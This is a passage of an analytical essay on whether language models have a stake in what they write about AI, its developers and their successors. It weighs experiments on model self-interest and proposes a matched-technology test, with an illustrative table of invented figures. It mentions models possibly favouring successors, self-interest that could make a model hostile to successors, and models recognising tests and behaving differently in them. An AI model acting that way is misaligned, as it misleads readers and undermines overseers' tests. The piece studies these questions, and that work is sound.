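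The experiment also complicates the idea of a model's self-interest, which depends on what the model identifies with. If a company replaces a model and deletes the old weights, a model that identifies with its weights comes to an end, so self-interest could make it hostile to its successors. A model that identifies with its family continues through them, and self-interest could make it enthusiastic about them. Anyone who accuses a model of praising its successors out of self-interest therefore has to specify what they think the model identifies with.

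These were choices in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each copy only once. They didn't test whether any model would act on such a preference or write about future AI more favourably.

### Tool, interested author or slanted source

One view is that a model is only a tool, so it has no motives and cannot have a conflict of interest. In an account of its models that Finke and Casper quote, DeepSeek states that "the technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application." Gnerre and Biassoni write that chatbots have no intrinsic motivation, emotions or consciousness.

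A tool can be biased without having motives, as a bathroom scale is when it reads two kilos too low. Finke and Casper's definition of neutrality doesn't mention motives. They call a technology neutral if it does not further its maker's goals beyond the exchange that benefits both maker and user. In their tests, the xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI models did not meet this definition, whether or not the models have motives.

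The opposite view is that the model has a stake in what it writes. It has a name, a maker and probable successors, and it can speak about all three in the first person, so readers should discount its words as they would those of a person in the same position. Claude's forecasts fit this view, as do the choices of some of the models Hao and Ho retrained.

Most of the other evidence doesn't show models favoring themselves or their developers. GPT models forecast the same future whichever company the user named, and Gemini leaned slightly against its own developer. Models showed no clear preference for their own writing, and those without added training left decisions about their successors to the operator. Models' descriptions of themselves also fitted other models almost as well, and a model that can't tell itself apart from its competitors can hardly promote its own interests.

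This evidence is weaker than it looks if models recognise tests and behave differently in them. For the instrumental reasons that Omohundro and Bostrom described, later models may also acquire interests that current ones lack.

Models' pessimistic answers also seem to be evidence against the idea that they write to promote their own kind. The models in Kauk's survey typically put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, which a model promoting AI would be unlikely to do. Their estimate was higher than the median AI researcher's but lower than the researchers' mean.

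Predictions of catastrophe can also benefit an AI developer, because people who believe that its product could end the world must also believe that it is powerful. Van Es and Nguyen argue that debates about superhuman AI feed the hype about what the technology can do. Models that recommend AI careers, overestimate AI salaries and give a 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore be consistent, since each answer treats AI as extremely important. These answers don't show whether models also predict good outcomes from AI, but Trabelsi and colleagues cite a study in which models expressed more positive attitudes to AGI than people did.

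On a middle view, a model is a source with known slants, like a report from a trade association. Readers can use it if they know roughly which way it leans and correct for that. This view fits the evidence best, because the slants are real but vary by developer and task. In Kauk's survey, for example, models from Chinese developers gave odds of catastrophe 1.25 times as high as American models did, after adjusting for price, release date and other differences. That would raise an estimate of 10% to about 12%.

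The middle view assumes that the model's slant is known, but nobody has measured how far any model leans when it writes a scenario for 2040, and a slant measured in one version may be gone in the next. When the job offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 58% of its reasoning summaries. Such a warning alerts the user to a possible bias, but the user would need to know its direction and size to correct for it.

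### A test with a matched technology

A model that describes the future has to choose some details over others, so it can't be neutral in the sense of having no viewpoint. But a researcher can test whether it treats AI the same way it treats a comparable technology. Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, is a reasonable comparison because it could also bring large benefits or cause a catastrophe.

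The researcher would ask the model for the probability that AI will have made most people better off by 2040, and for the probability that it will have caused a disaster that killed at least a million people. The same two questions about synthetic biology would follow in new chats, and a panel of people would answer all four. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| By 2040 | Model | Human panel | Difference |
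|---|---|---|---|
| AI has made most people better off | 72% | 55% | +17 points |
| Synthetic biology has made most people better off | 58% | 50% | +8 points |
| AI has caused a disaster | 10% | 6% | +4 points |
| Synthetic biology has caused a disaster | 5% | 4% | +1 point |

Each comparison on its own could mislead. The model gives AI a better chance of doing good than synthetic biology (72% against 58%), but AI may really be more promising. It is also more hopeful about AI than the panel is, but it may be more hopeful about technology in general. Subtracting one difference from the other deals with both problems:

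excess = (model on AI − panel on AI) − (model on biology − panel on biology).

The excess is 17 − 8 = 9 points for benefits and 4 − 1 = 3 points for disasters. The two are closer in size when measured in odds. The model's odds exceed the panel's by a factor of 2.1 for AI benefits and 1.4 for biology benefits, an excess factor of about 1.5. For disasters, the factors are 1.7 and 1.3, and the excess factor is about 1.4. This imaginary model would be exaggerating AI's importance for both benefits and disasters, but it would have looked merely optimistic on a test that covered only benefits.

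The result depends on how the researcher summarises the panel's answers. Kauk's typical model was above the AI researchers' median but below their mean, so the researcher should choose the measure before seeing any answers. The panel also has to be large. Suppose its estimates of disaster are as spread out as the AI researchers', with a standard deviation of 23 points, and different people answer the AI and biology questions. With 200 people per question, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, which is too wide to confirm an excess of 3 points. With 1,000 people per question, it is about 2 points.

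The panel's members may have biases of their own. AI researchers and biologists have careers in their own fields, so people who work in neither field would be a better choice. Using several comparison technologies would be safer than using one, because no single technology is a perfect match. Trabelsi and colleagues similarly compared AI degrees with several neighbouring fields.

Variations on the test would then help to find the cause of any excess. Some requests could name the model's developer and others a rival, which would show whether the answers favor the company. Some could ask about "you and your successors" and others about AI systems in general, which would show whether the model describes itself more favorably than other AI. Running the test on a version of the model saved before post-training would show whether tuning had added the slant.

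Rewording the prompts could not show whether a model has interests of its own, because a trained habit and a real interest could produce the same answers. Better evidence would come from tasks in which the model could help its successor only by doing worse at something its training rewarded, such as following the operator's instructions. If it repeatedly did so in unfamiliar situations, and nothing in the prompts or training data suggested it should, the case that it has interests of its own would be much stronger.
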